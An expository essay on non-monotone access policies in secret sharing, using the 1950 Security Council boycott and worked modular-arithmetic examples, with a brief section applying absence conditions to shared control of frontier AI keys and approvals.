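# Rules that let a group act only when a member is absent: non-monotone access policies and the shared control of AI systems

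## Access structures, thresholds and three meanings of "absent"

Shared control means dividing the power to take an action among several people, organisations or machines, so that none of them can take it alone. A company that requires three signatures on every cheque uses it. Shared-control rules nearly always specify who must take part. A rarer kind lets the group act only while a certain member is absent. Cryptographers call such a rule non-monotone, and it is much harder to enforce than the ordinary kind.

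### The Security Council in 1950

In the summer of 1950 the United Nations Security Council took decisions on the Korean War that it could hardly have taken with all its members in the room. The Council then had eleven members, five of them permanent: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice up to 1954, gives the rule of the time. A decision on anything beyond procedure needed seven votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". (The figure has been nine votes out of fifteen since August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*; the words about permanent members stayed.)

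The Soviet representative boycotted the UN Security Council from 17 January to 1 August 1950 in protest at the presence of a representative of China's Nationalist government, which had lost the mainland to the Communists. North Korea attacked South Korea in June, and the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* lists four resolutions on Korea in the following weeks. On 25 June the Council called for a ceasefire by nine votes to none, with one abstention. Two days later it recommended that member states help South Korea repel the attack. The official text of that resolution, *Resolution 83 (1950)*, records seven votes in favour, the minimum needed, with Yugoslavia against, Egypt and India not voting, and the Soviet Union absent. The other two resolutions passed on 7 and 31 July.

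After the Soviet representative returned, the Council voted on 6 September on an American draft that condemned North Korea and asked all states to refrain from helping it. Nine members voted for the draft and one abstained, but it failed because the Soviet Union voted against it. Nine votes had been enough on 25 June, when the Soviet representative was absent.

The Soviet government argued that the summer's resolutions were invalid because the Charter requires the concurring votes of the permanent members, and an absent member does not concur. Other members replied that absence is not a negative vote, that the Council's practice was to treat it like an abstention, and that every permanent member present had concurred. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) later supported part of that reply. The Court found that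 the Council had consistently let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and that a permanent member who wants to block one "has only to cast a negative vote". Its ruling was about abstention and did not settle whether a resolution is valid when a permanent member is absent.

On the Council's own reading, then, the same resolutions could have passed in June if the Soviet representative had attended and abstained, since absence was only one way of not objecting. A rule that requires a member's absence is different, and distinguishing the two requires some terminology.

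### Parties, shares and thresholds

A *party* is a person, organisation or machine that holds part of the power to authorise an action. The *access structure* is the list of all groups of parties allowed to act. In many systems the power is a secret, such as a signing key or the combination of a safe. Each party holds a *share*, which is a piece of secret data that is useless alone and that the party can contribute when it agrees. The most common arrangement is a *threshold scheme*, in which any t of n parties can act and fewer than t cannot.

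*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members and must be able to open the cabinet. So there is one lock for each possible group of five, which makes 462. Each scientist needs a key to every lock that blocks a group of five drawn from the other ten, which makes 252.

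Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. When the threshold is two, the curve is a straight line, and the scheme works because two points determine a line and one point does not.

Here is the scheme for three parties, A, B and C, any two of whom should be able to recover the secret. The arithmetic uses only the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, and anything outside that range wraps round, so that 13 becomes 2 and −5 becomes 6. Because 11 is prime, division (except by zero) works too. Let the secret be 7. A dealer, who sets the scheme up and then leaves, picks a slope at random from the eleven numbers. Say it comes out as 3. The line is

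q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

and the secret is its height at x = 0. The dealer hands out three other points on it:

- A receives q(1) = 10.
- B receives q(2) = 13, which is 2.
- C receives q(3) = 16, which is 5.

Suppose A and C agree to act. They hold the points (1, 10) and (3, 5), so the slope between them is (5 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −5/2, which equals 6/2 = 3 modulo 11. Moving one step back from A's point to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. B and C can recover the same secret. The slope between their points, (2, 2) and (3, 5), is 5 − 2 = 3, and moving two steps back from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

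B alone knows only that the line passes through (2, 2). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1. If it were 1, the slope would be 6, since 1 + 12 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely and B has learned nothing about the secret. A real system uses a far larger prime, and for a higher threshold t it replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, but the argument is the same.

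Shamir pointed out that a suitable threshold gives a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. The minority blocks by withholding its shares, so staying away amounts to refusing. If the Council's power to decide had been a secret that needed a share from each of the five permanent members, the Soviet boycott would have stopped every decision until August. The Soviet government read the Charter in roughly this way.

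### Monotone and non-monotone

Threshold rules are only a small part of the possible access structures. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, consider four trustees in two pairs, where either pair may open the secret but no mixed couple may. No threshold scheme can enforce this rule, even if some trustees get extra shares. Each pair must hold at least the threshold of t shares, so at least one trustee in each pair holds t/2 or more. Those two trustees together can therefore open the secret, although they come from different pairs. Benaloh and Leichter handle this case by writing the policy as a formula of ANDs and ORs and splitting the secret along the formula. Their method works for every monotone access structure, meaning one where adding members to a group that can open the secret never stops it from doing so.

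An access structure is *monotone* if adding members to an allowed group always leaves it allowed (if G is allowed and G ⊆ H, then H is allowed). It is *non-monotone* if adding some member can turn an allowed group into a forbidden one. Benaloh and Leichter found it hard to imagine a meaningful way of sharing a secret without monotonicity. Dibert and Csirmaz (2013), in *Infinite Secret Sharing*, make monotonicity part of the definition of an access structure, arguing that extra members should not take away a group's ability to recover the secret. Non-monotone access structures are then impossible by definition, so asking whether they are meaningful requires the wider definition, under which any list of groups counts as an access structure.

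An access structure can also be written as a Boolean function F, which is easier to calculate with. Each party has a variable that is 1 if the party is in the group and 0 if it is not. F takes the resulting string of zeros and ones and returns 1 for "allowed" or 0 for "forbidden". F is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. *Towards Breaking the Exponential Barrier for General Secret Sharing* (Liu, Vaikuntanathan and Wee, 2017) states the secret-sharing problem this way for both monotone and non-monotone policies.

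Now take four key-holders, A, B, C and X, and the policy "at least two of A, B and C, and X absent". Perhaps A, B and C are directors who must decide whether to investigate X. As a function, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the policy reads

F(a, b, c, x) = ((a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)) ∧ ¬x.

Four parties can form sixteen groups, including the empty one. The policy forbids the eight that contain X. It also forbids the empty group and the groups containing only A, B or C, because they have fewer than two members. The four allowed groups are {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The function is non-monotone because adding X to the allowed group {A, B} makes it forbidden, so F(1, 1, 0, 0) = 1 but F(1, 1, 0, 1) = 0.

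### What "X is absent" can mean

The symbol ¬x is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, "X must be absent" can express at least three different requirements, and the 1950 dispute involved all of them.

"Absent" may mean that *X's consent does not count*. A and B need each other's agreement, and X's agreement cannot replace either, even if X is in the room. The Soviet government argued that the resolution of 27 June had only six valid votes, because the seventh came from a Chinese representative with no right to cast it. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must likewise abstain when the Council votes on certain peaceful ways of settling it. Somebody has to decide whom such a rule excludes. In 1951 Egypt argued that five Council members had to abstain on a complaint about shipping in the Suez Canal because they had too great an interest in it. The five disagreed, and all of them voted.

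"Absent" may mean that *X has not objected*. X has the power to stop the others and has not used it. Most of the Council understood the Soviet Union's absence this way.

Or it may mean that *X is taking no part at all*, whether by voting, speaking or contributing in any other way. The Soviet representative had announced in January that his government would regard as illegal any decision in which the Chinese representative participated. That is a true absence condition, a requirement that a named party not take part, and it is stricter than a complaint about one vote. Leaving aside the separate argument over the missing Soviet vote, the resolution of 25 June would still have passed without China's vote, with eight in favour, while that of 27 June would have dropped to six and failed, but if China's participation was itself the defect, both failed.

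Suppose that, of the four key-holders, A and B want to act and C is away. Whether they may act depends on what X does and on which meaning of "absent" the policy uses.

| What X does | X's consent does not count | X has not objected | X is taking no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away and sends no word | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Attends and says nothing | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Attends and agrees | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
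| Objects | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the right-hand column matches the list of four allowed groups. In the left-hand column, X makes no difference, so {A, B, X} may act whenever {A, B} may, and the policy is monotone.

Whether a system can enforce the policy also depends on which meaning of "absent" it uses. The dealer can easily discount X's consent by running the two-out-of-three scheme above for A, B and C and giving X no share. (In a two-out-of-four scheme with X as the fourth member, A and X could act together.) A rule about objections is harder to enforce, because X needs a way to object and enough time to do so, and whoever releases the action must be able to tell that no objection arrived. X's silence doesn't show whether X is content with the proposal or never heard of it. Keeping X out altogether is harder still, and shares alone cannot do it, because A, B and X can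 always act together using only A's and B's shares.

### Why the question arises for AI

Several institutions already help control the most capable AI models, and there are proposals to add more. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a field with several partly independent centres of control, each with its own lever. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the American government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) during training, so that nobody can release the model until an outside body supplies the key, or several bodies supply it jointly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists schemes in which a large training run starts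 only once every required party has signed. These last two designs specify whose approval is required. But a party with a good claim to a share in most decisions may have to stay out of a few. A developer, for example, may have to stay out when others judge whether its own model passed a safety test, as may an AI agent (a trained model that acts through tools and may hold approval rights or keys) when the vote is on its own permissions. Governments may also want to exclude each other. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, the American framework for such models was still unpublished in October, and it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

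## Why pooled shares cannot require someone to be absent

Suppose the directors A, B and C ask a dealer for shares that work only while X is away. The scheme will fail whatever the dealer gives X, even data designed to spoil the calculation.

In Shamir's scheme with the secret 7, A and B can recover the 7 from their own two points. If X adds a number, whether it is another point on the line or a random number, A and B can still recover the 7 by the same calculation, without using X's number.

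### The argument in general

The general proof has four steps.

1. The dealer turns the secret s and some random numbers into shares v_A, v_B, v_C and v_X.
2. The policy allows {A, B}, so there is a procedure R that always recovers the secret from their shares: R(v_A, v_B) = s.
3. Define a second procedure by R′(v_A, v_B, v_X) = R(v_A, v_B). It takes three shares and throws the third away.
4. A, B and X hold everything that R′ needs, so they can compute s. But the policy forbids {A, B, X}, so the scheme does not enforce the policy.

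The same steps work for any allowed group and any larger group that contains it. They also work against schemes whose secrecy rests on a hard computational problem, because R′ takes no longer to run than R. Specialists regard the result as elementary, and *Better Secret-Sharing via Robust Conditional Disclosure of Secrets* (Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues, 2020) covers it in one sentence of a footnote.

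A second version of the proof uses entropy, and it rules out some half-measures too. The entropy H(S) of a secret S is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. For eleven equally likely values it is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Write H(S | V_G) for the average uncertainty that remains once a group G has seen its own shares. A scheme is perfect if this is 0 for every allowed group and still the full H(S) for every forbidden one. Extra information cannot increase average uncertainty, so

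0 ≤ H(S | V_A, V_B, V_X) ≤ H(S | V_A, V_B) = 0.

The policy requires A, B and X together to have 3.46 bits of uncertainty about the secret, but they have none. The policy can be met only if H(S) = 0, which means everybody already knows the secret. *Two-Stage Secret Sharing* (Murata and Shibata, 2026) lists that case separately in its statement of the theorem.

X's arrival also cannot reduce a group from full knowledge of the secret to partial knowledge, or from partial knowledge to none. Ogata and Kurosawa (1998), in *Some Basic Properties of General Nonperfect Secret Sharing Schemes*, studied schemes in which some groups learn only part of the secret, which allows smaller shares. They proved that such a scheme exists only if the list of groups that recover the whole secret and the list of groups that learn anything about it are both monotone.

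### Every monotone policy can be enforced

Non-monotone policies are the only ones that pooled shares cannot enforce. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993), in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, the journal version of a 1987 conference paper, proved that every monotone access structure has a secret-sharing scheme. Their method generalises the padlocks on Shamir's cabinet. They list the maximal forbidden groups, make one share for each, and give that share to everyone outside the group. Recovering the secret requires every share. Any forbidden group is contained in one of the listed groups, so it lacks that group's share. An allowed group always has a member outside each listed group, so its members together hold every share.

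The formula method of Benaloh and Leichter often produces smaller shares. To pass a value through an OR, the dealer gives the same value to both sides. To pass it through an AND, the dealer splits it into two random numbers that add up to it. Suppose the policy is (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), with two pairs of trustees, and the secret is again 7, modulo 11. At the OR, the dealer assigns 7 to both pairs. For the first pair, the dealer picks 4 at random for A, which leaves 3 for B. For the second, the dealer picks 9 for C, which leaves 9 for D, since 18 is 7 modulo 11. Either pair can add its numbers to get 7. A and C together learn nothing about the secret, because their numbers, 4 and 9, are random and unrelated.

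There is no rule for NOT. The dealer would need to hand out a number that stops being useful when somebody else's number turns up beside it, and A and B can always leave the other number out of the sum. (Paired shares are an attempt to supply a rule for NOT by changing what X holds.)

Every monotone policy has a scheme, by the theorem, but the shares may be enormous. Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, showed that n parties never need more than 2^(⌈n/2⌉−1) + 1 bits each for every bit of the secret. For ten parties that is 17 bits, so a 256-bit key needs shares of at most 544 bytes. For a hundred parties it is more than 500 trillion bits. Nir also showed that linear schemes, in which every share is a weighted sum of the secret and random numbers, cannot do much better for most policies. Non-linear schemes do slightly better, and nobody knows how much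 further they could improve. The best lower bound that covers them is tiny by comparison. Williamson (2026), in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, used an argument constructed with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to show that some policies for 99 parties need shares totalling at least 1,155 times the size of the secret. These limits matter little to a committee of ten institutions, because their shares would be small under any monotone policy.

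### The two nearest monotone policies

If the directors must use a monotone policy, they can look for the one closest to the policy they wanted, F, which lets a group act only when it includes at least two of A, B and C and X is absent. A monotone policy can differ from F by allowing groups that F forbids or by forbidding groups that F allows.

Take first a monotone policy M that allows every group F allows. If F allows K, then M allows K, and because M is monotone it also allows every group that contains K. So M must allow at least the groups picked out by

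F⁺(G) = 1 exactly when F(K) = 1 for some K ⊆ G.

F⁺ is itself monotone, so it is the smallest monotone policy that contains F.

Now take a monotone policy M that allows only groups F allows. If M allows G, it allows every group H that contains G, and F must then allow all of those as well. So M can allow at most the groups picked out by

F⁻(G) = 1 exactly when F(H) = 1 for every H ⊇ G.

F⁻ is monotone too, and it is the largest monotone policy inside F.

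For the directors, the smallest groups that F allows are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. A group contains one of these whenever it has at least two of A, B and C, whatever X does. Hence

F⁺(a, b, c, x) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c).

The variable x has dropped out. F⁺ allows eight groups: the four that the directors wanted, and the same four with X added. In the other direction, every group is contained in {A, B, C, X}, which F forbids. So no group passes the test, and

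F⁻(a, b, c, x) = 0.

Nobody may ever act.

A dealer who applies the two standard constructions to F without noticing that it is non-monotone gets these results. Splitting the secret separately among the members of each smallest allowed group gives F⁺. Under the method of Ito and colleagues, the only largest forbidden group is {A, B, C, X}, so the dealer makes a single share for everyone outside that group. Nobody is outside it, so nobody receives the share and the secret is lost.

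Any policy of the form "some monotone condition on the others, and X absent" has the same fate, because the group of everybody includes X. A softer rule can fare better. Suppose A and B may act together when X is away, and may also act in front of X provided that C agrees:

(a ∧ b ∧ ¬x) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ c).

This rule allows the group of all four. The smallest monotone policy that contains it is a ∧ b, and the largest inside it is a ∧ b ∧ c. A cautious designer can therefore require C's agreement every time. A and B can then no longer act alone when X is away, but the stricter policy allows no group that the original rule forbids. If an outside party can stand in for X's absence, ordinary shares may be good enough.

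### What shares can do about X

The simplest course is to adopt F⁺ and give X no share. *Optimal multiple assignments based on integer programming in secret sharing schemes* defines a share as significant if adding it turns some forbidden group into an allowed one, and notes that any other share can have size zero. Under F⁺, X's share is never significant. X can still attend, argue and pressure the others. A can also give X a copy of A's share, which lets X and B act without A.

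The dealer can instead make X's share necessary, with the policy x ∧ ((a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)). The AND rule splits 7 into, say, 5 for X and 2 for the directors, and the dealer shares the 2 among A, B and C with a two-out-of-three scheme. X can now veto by withholding the 5. This is nearly the reverse of an absence condition, since the group can act only when X takes part. The group is also blocked when X is ill or has lost the share. And if the parties pool their shares to recover the secret, the veto works only until X first agrees, because the others then know the secret. Threshold cryptography avoids this problem. Desmedt and Jajodia's *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* describes it as a way for the parties to sign or decrypt with their shares without revealing anything new about the key. X can therefore agree to one use of the key and still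 refuse the next.

Blocking a threshold scheme takes n − t + 1 refusals, because only t − 1 parties then remain. That means two refusals in a two-out-of-three scheme, and five out of eleven on the Security Council of 1950, ignoring the permanent members' veto. For other monotone policies, swapping AND and OR in the formula shows which groups can block. With two pairs of trustees, (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) becomes (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d), so one refusal from each pair is enough. These blocking rules are also monotone, since a further refusal never lifts a block.

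### Removing X with new shares

If X already has a share, the others can try to make it useless by moving the secret to a different access structure. Desmedt and Jajodia worked out how to do this without anyone recovering the secret in the process. One of their examples is the United Nations, whose membership has grown so much that a majority of its original members would no longer be a majority today.

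Suppose any two of A, B, C and X can recover the secret 7. A, B and C hold 10, 2 and 5 as before, and X holds 8, the value of the line 7 + 3x at x = 4, modulo 11. A and B want a new two-out-of-three scheme without X. Each treats its own share as a secret and splits it among A, B and C using a new random line. Since the secret equals twice A's old share minus B's, each holder computes its new share as twice the number it received from A minus the number it received from B.

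| | for A | for B | for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 10, using 10 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| B splits 2, using 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, which has the same height at x = 0 as the old line. X's old share, 8, lies on the old line, so it doesn't help anyone who holds only a new share.

The new rules then depend on the last step, in which the old holders erase their old shares and the temporary numbers. If C keeps the old 5, then C and X can work out the old slope, (8 − 5) / (4 − 3) = 3, and recover the secret, 5 − 3 × 3 = −4, which is 7. The new scheme includes C but does not allow C to act with X, and the old shares would let them do so. According to Desmedt and Jajodia, it is enough for a group that could have blocked under the old policy to erase its data. Here that takes 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 parties. Nobody can count on X to erase anything,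 so A, B and C must all do it. With an old threshold of three, two erasures would have been enough.

A party cannot prove that it has erased a share, because it may have made a copy. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) gets round this by encoding the shares in quantum states. Measuring such a state in a certain way destroys the useful information and yields a certificate that the dealer can check. The paper gives a construction for every monotone access structure, provided that the holders do not communicate before they delete. It also gives a threshold scheme that withstands an attacker who keeps collecting and deleting shares. Quantum shares would make removal verifiable but would not produce an absence condition, because A and B could still act with X present.

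The other remedy is to change the secret. Li and Poovendran, in *Broadcast Enforced Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, examine schemes for removing members one at a time when the dealer can no longer send private messages. The dealer has to assume that a removed member's share is public. Any t − 1 of the other members can then combine their shares with it to recover the secret, which lowers the threshold by one. So after each removal the group changes to a new secret, which the remaining members compute from data they already hold and a public message from the dealer.

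Li and Poovendran found that this could fail even before the removal. Suppose there are five parties, any two of whom can recover the first secret. In the scheme they examined, the dealer prepares for a first removal by dividing the second secret among all five in advance, so that any three parts recover it. When one party, X, leaves, the dealer publishes X's part, and any two of the remaining four can combine theirs with it. But any three of the original five can pool their parts at the start, and if X is one of them, X knows the second secret before leaving. Li and Poovendran therefore require that all the shares and all earlier messages together reveal nothing about the next secret, which means each message must be at least as long as the secret. They concluded that even then, if members collude, the dealer can only delay the loss of control.

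A new secret also has to replace the old one wherever the old one is used. If the secret is a signing key, whoever checks the signatures must stop accepting those made with the old key. If it decrypts a file, anyone who kept the old key and a copy of the encrypted file can still read it.

### What the proof assumes

The impossibility proof assumes that each party holds fixed data, which is the same whether or not X takes part. Conditional disclosure of secrets, a technique that Applebaum and colleagues use to build schemes with smaller shares, drops this assumption. In a small example, two servers hold one bit each, and a referee who knows both bits should learn a secret bit s only if they are equal. This condition is non-monotone, since 0 and 0 pass but 0 and 1 fail. The servers also share two random bits, h₀ and h₁, which the referee does not know. The first server sends h₀ if its own bit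 is 0 and h₁ if it is 1. The second server chooses the same way but adds s (modulo 2) before sending. If the servers' own bits are equal, the referee adds the two messages and gets s. If they differ, the referee has two unrelated random bits. But if the first server sends both h₀ and h₁, the referee learns s in every case, so the scheme enforces the condition only if each server sends just the message that matches its true bit.

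The proof also assumes that the parties can pool their shares and compute whatever they like. Suppose instead that the last piece of the secret sits inside a device that checks who is asking. A and B cannot run R without the device, which can refuse when it detects X. The device then enforces the absence condition, and everyone has to trust it to recognise X.

Finally, X can be present and stay silent. A and B then pool exactly the shares they would have pooled if X were absent, so no calculation on those shares can distinguish the two cases. A mechanism that depends on X speaking up, such as a negative vote, works only if X has a reason to speak. A director under investigation has one, because announcing their presence would stop the vote, but a developer who hopes to influence the verdict on its own model would do better to stay silent.

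## Negative votes and paired shares

Albrecht Beutelspacher's 1989 paper *How to Say "No"* describes a scheme that gives every user one positive and one negative vote. Any t positive votes determine the secret, but s negative votes prevent the group from recovering it. In Shamir's example, any six of eleven scientists can open a cabinet, so six must refuse to keep it shut. Negative votes let the designer set the two thresholds separately so that, for example, any two scientists can block the rest.

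### How a negative vote spoils the result

Beutelspacher used projective geometry and represented votes as points. In a small example in three-dimensional space, t and s both equal 2, and the possible secrets are the points of a public line S. All the positive votes lie on a line P, which crosses S at the true secret. All the negative votes lie on a line N, which crosses S at a different point and does not share a plane with P. A machine collects the votes, finds the smallest flat figure that contains them all (a line, a plane or the whole space), and computes where that figure meets S.

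Two positive votes give the line P, which meets S at the secret. Adding one negative vote widens the line to a plane, but the plane still meets S only at the secret, so a single objector can't stop the machine from recovering it. A second negative vote adds all of N. The figure then contains two different points of S, and therefore all of S, so the machine can no longer determine which point is the secret.

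Shamir's scheme can do the same job with well-known tools from the theory of error-correcting codes. In the earlier example, the line is 7 + 3x modulo 11, the secret is 7, and A, B and C hold the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). X's negative vote can be the point (4, 1), which is off the line because the line has height 8 at x = 4. If A, B and X all vote, no line passes through their three points, and a machine that requires one will stop.

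Beutelspacher described the attack on his own scheme. Anyone who sees the points can try subsets until one leaves out the negative points. In the example, A's and B's points give the secret 7, A's and X's give 2, and B's and X's give 3. The attacker can try all three values in the lock. If C has also voted in favour, the attacker can identify the secret without the lock, because every pair drawn from A, B and C gives 7, while the three pairs that include X give 2, 3 and 6. With eleven points on view and a threshold of six, a computer can quickly try all 462 subsets.

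Error-correcting codes make the attack even faster. Suppose m points are visible and e of them are wrong. Two different polynomials of degree below t can agree at no more than t − 1 points, so if m is at least t + 2e, only one such polynomial fits all but e of the points. Standard decoders find it without searching through subsets. With a threshold of two, four points that include one negative vote just meet this condition.

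Disguising the negative votes helps very little. In Shamir's scheme, t or more holders can work together to make fake shares that nobody can tell from real ones, but only if the attacker sees fewer than t real shares, which is too few to recover the secret anyway.

Beutelspacher concluded that the machine that evaluates the votes must be trustworthy and keep its inputs secret. These conditions are not quite enough, because if A and B can read their own positive votes, they can combine them on paper without using the machine. The votes must therefore be stored on sealed cards that their owners cannot read, or the machine must supply a piece of the secret. The machine must also refuse votes after voting ends. Otherwise A and B can wait until X has left and insert their cards again.

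The title of Obana and Kurosawa's three-page note, *Veto is Impossible in Secret Sharing Schemes* (1996), contradicts the idea of a negative vote. The title is right for votes that the parties pool and process themselves, and the procedure R′, which discards X's data, is enough to prove it. A party can still veto by withholding a necessary share. The argument doesn't apply to Beutelspacher's machine because the parties can't choose which votes go into the calculation, so any force the negative vote has comes from the machine.

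Even with a perfect machine, the scheme enforces only the rule that X has not objected, because X can attend and cast no vote.

### Two shares for each party

A negative vote is something extra that X hands in, so the others can ignore it. With paired shares, the others instead need something that is available only when X is away. Amos Beimel and Yuval Ishai defined this idea in 2001 as non-monotone secret sharing, and Liu, Vaikuntanathan and Wee later found a way to make the shares much smaller.

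The dealer makes two shares for each party, such as A₀ and A₁ for party A. When a group acts, each party in the group releases its share numbered 1, and the share numbered 0 is released for each party outside it. The released shares must determine the secret if the policy allows the group, and must reveal nothing about the secret otherwise. Ordinary secret sharing is the special case in which every share numbered 0 is blank.

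If A and B act alone, the released shares are A₁, B₁, C₀ and X₀. If X joins them, X₁ replaces X₀. The larger group therefore lacks X₀, which the smaller group had. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because it assumes that a larger group holds everything a smaller one does.

Paired shares need no new cryptography, because a paired scheme for n parties is an ordinary monotone scheme for 2n. Suppose that A and B may act when X is away, while A and C may act when X is present:

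(a ∧ b ∧ ¬x) ∨ (a ∧ c ∧ x).

Now treat X₀ and X₁ as the shares of two separate parties, with variables x₀ and x₁, and write x₀ wherever the policy has ¬x and x₁ wherever it has x:

(a ∧ b ∧ x₀) ∨ (a ∧ c ∧ x₁).

The new formula contains no NOT, so it is monotone, and the dealer can split the secret along it with the usual rules for AND and OR. The same method works for every policy, since any policy can be written with NOT in front of single variables only. At worst, the dealer lists all the allowed groups and states who is in and who is out of each one.

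The new formula also covers cases that the original policy does not. If X₀ and X₁ are both released, A can act with either B or C, whether or not X is present. Each party has a pair of shares, of which neither, the first, the second or both can be released, so four parties give 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations. The definition gives a guarantee only for the 16 in which exactly one share of each pair is released. Someone has to make sure that no pair ever has both shares released.

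### The directors' policy, and who holds r

For the directors, who want any two of A, B and C to be able to act provided that X is absent, most of the sixteen-way machinery falls away. The shares A₀, B₀, C₀ and X₁ can all be blank. The monotone formula is

((a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)) ∧ x₀,

and the dealer can build it in three steps.

1. Pick a random number r and add it to the secret. With the secret 7 and r = 6, the masked value is 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
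2. Share the masked value among A, B and C with a two-out-of-three scheme. On the line 2 + x, A gets 3, B gets 4 and C gets 5.
3. Make r the "absent" share, X₀.

Suppose A and B act and r is revealed. Their points give a slope of 1 and a masked value of 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting r gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, and this is the secret. If r is not revealed, they know only that the secret plus r equals 2, so they learn nothing about the secret. Someone who has only r also learns nothing about it, because r is random.

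Formally, this is a perfect scheme for a policy that pooled shares cannot enforce. But r must be stored somewhere until it is released, and whoever holds it decides what the scheme does in practice.

| Who holds r | Who can act in practice |
|---|---|
| X | any two directors, but only with X's help |
| A | A with either B or C, whatever X does |
| A, B and C each have a copy | any two directors, whatever X does |
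| An independent custodian | any two directors, once the custodian releases r |

Although r is X's share, giving it to X doesn't work, because nothing makes X hand it over when absent or keep it back when present. X can hand over r while present to pass a decision X favours, or keep r while absent to block one X opposes. Even if r is called an "absent" share, this is the same as the veto scheme, in which X's share is necessary.

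An ally of X is no better as a holder. If A has r and wants X in the meeting, A releases r while X is present, and B and C, who might have insisted on the rule, cannot act without A. If all the directors have copies of r, the absence condition disappears and the policy becomes the ordinary two-out-of-three rule.

That leaves a custodian, K, who is independent of X and the directors and releases r only after checking that X is taking no part. The number r then serves as a *statement of absence*, a trusted body's statement that a named party is not taking part. The shares now enforce the policy "two of A, B and C, together with K", which is monotone. K checks the non-monotone condition, X's absence, and theorems about shares do not apply to that check.

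The arrangement still has some merit. K never learns the secret from r, and even K and one corrupt director together learn nothing about it, because they are one point short of the masked value. The directors therefore need to trust K only on whether X is taking part, and can keep everything else from K. But a careless or bribed custodian can release r while X is present, and a stubborn or unreachable one can block a decision that the policy allows.

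The dealer can reduce both risks by sharing r among several custodians. With five custodians and a threshold of three, it takes three bad custodians to release r or to block it. Sharing r helps little if all five rely on the same evidence. For example, if they all check the same attendance list while X is listening in by telephone, they will all wrongly conclude that X is absent.

Another weakness is that r has no date, whereas a signed and dated statement of absence applies to only one meeting. Once K has released r, A and B can write it down, and any two directors who have it can then recover the secret even when X is present. This may not matter if the secret opens a file once, but if it is a signing key that the directors will use for years, the absence condition protects only the first use. To avoid this, the dealer can prepare a new secret and a new r for every decision. Alternatively,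 the directors and K can use threshold cryptography, in which K contributes to each signature without handing over r and so can check for X every time.

### Conditional disclosure of secrets

Paired shares belong to a family of protocols called conditional disclosure of secrets, in which a referee learns the servers' secret only if their inputs meet some condition. The earlier example had two servers with one bit each. Applebaum and colleagues describe a general form that allows more servers and larger inputs. Each server sends one message without seeing the others' inputs or messages.

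Another equality example uses inputs from 0 to 6. The two servers share a random function h(x) = ax + b, which the referee does not know. Both a and b are picked at random from the same seven numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The first server sends h of its input. The second computes h of its own input, adds the secret, and sends the result.

Suppose a = 3 and b = 2, so h(x) = 3x + 2, and the secret is 6. If both inputs are 4, then h(4) = 14, which is 0 modulo 7. The first message is 0 and the second is 0 + 6 = 6, so the referee subtracts and gets 6. If the first server's input is 1 instead, its message is h(1) = 5, while the second message is still 6. Subtracting now gives 1, which is wrong. The referee cannot recover the secret because it knows only one point on a random line, (1, 5), and needs the line's height at 4. As in Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two, one point leaves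 every height there equally likely.

Each party's input can be a single bit, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The party then has two possible messages, which are its paired shares. Liu and colleagues used this to build a paired scheme for every policy. They add one more server, which holds the complete table of the policy, with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups. The n parties' bits together select one entry, and the referee should get the secret if that entry is "allowed".

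A simple protocol would use a separate random mask for every entry and send a message about as long as the table. Liu and colleagues borrowed a shorter encoding from private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record from a database without revealing which one. The encoding represents each entry's position as a list of numbers modulo 6, and the length of that list largely determines message size. Each party can compute a part of the encoding from its own bit, and multiplying the parts together gives the list.

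The resulting shares have 2^(O(√n log n)) bits, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. With this result, Liu and colleagues disproved the conjecture that some policies need paired shares totaling 2^(Ω(n)) bits, meaning an exponent at least proportional to n. The conjecture was natural because every paired scheme for n parties can be built from a monotone scheme for 2n, and cryptographers generally believed that some monotone policies need shares whose size is exponential in the number of parties.

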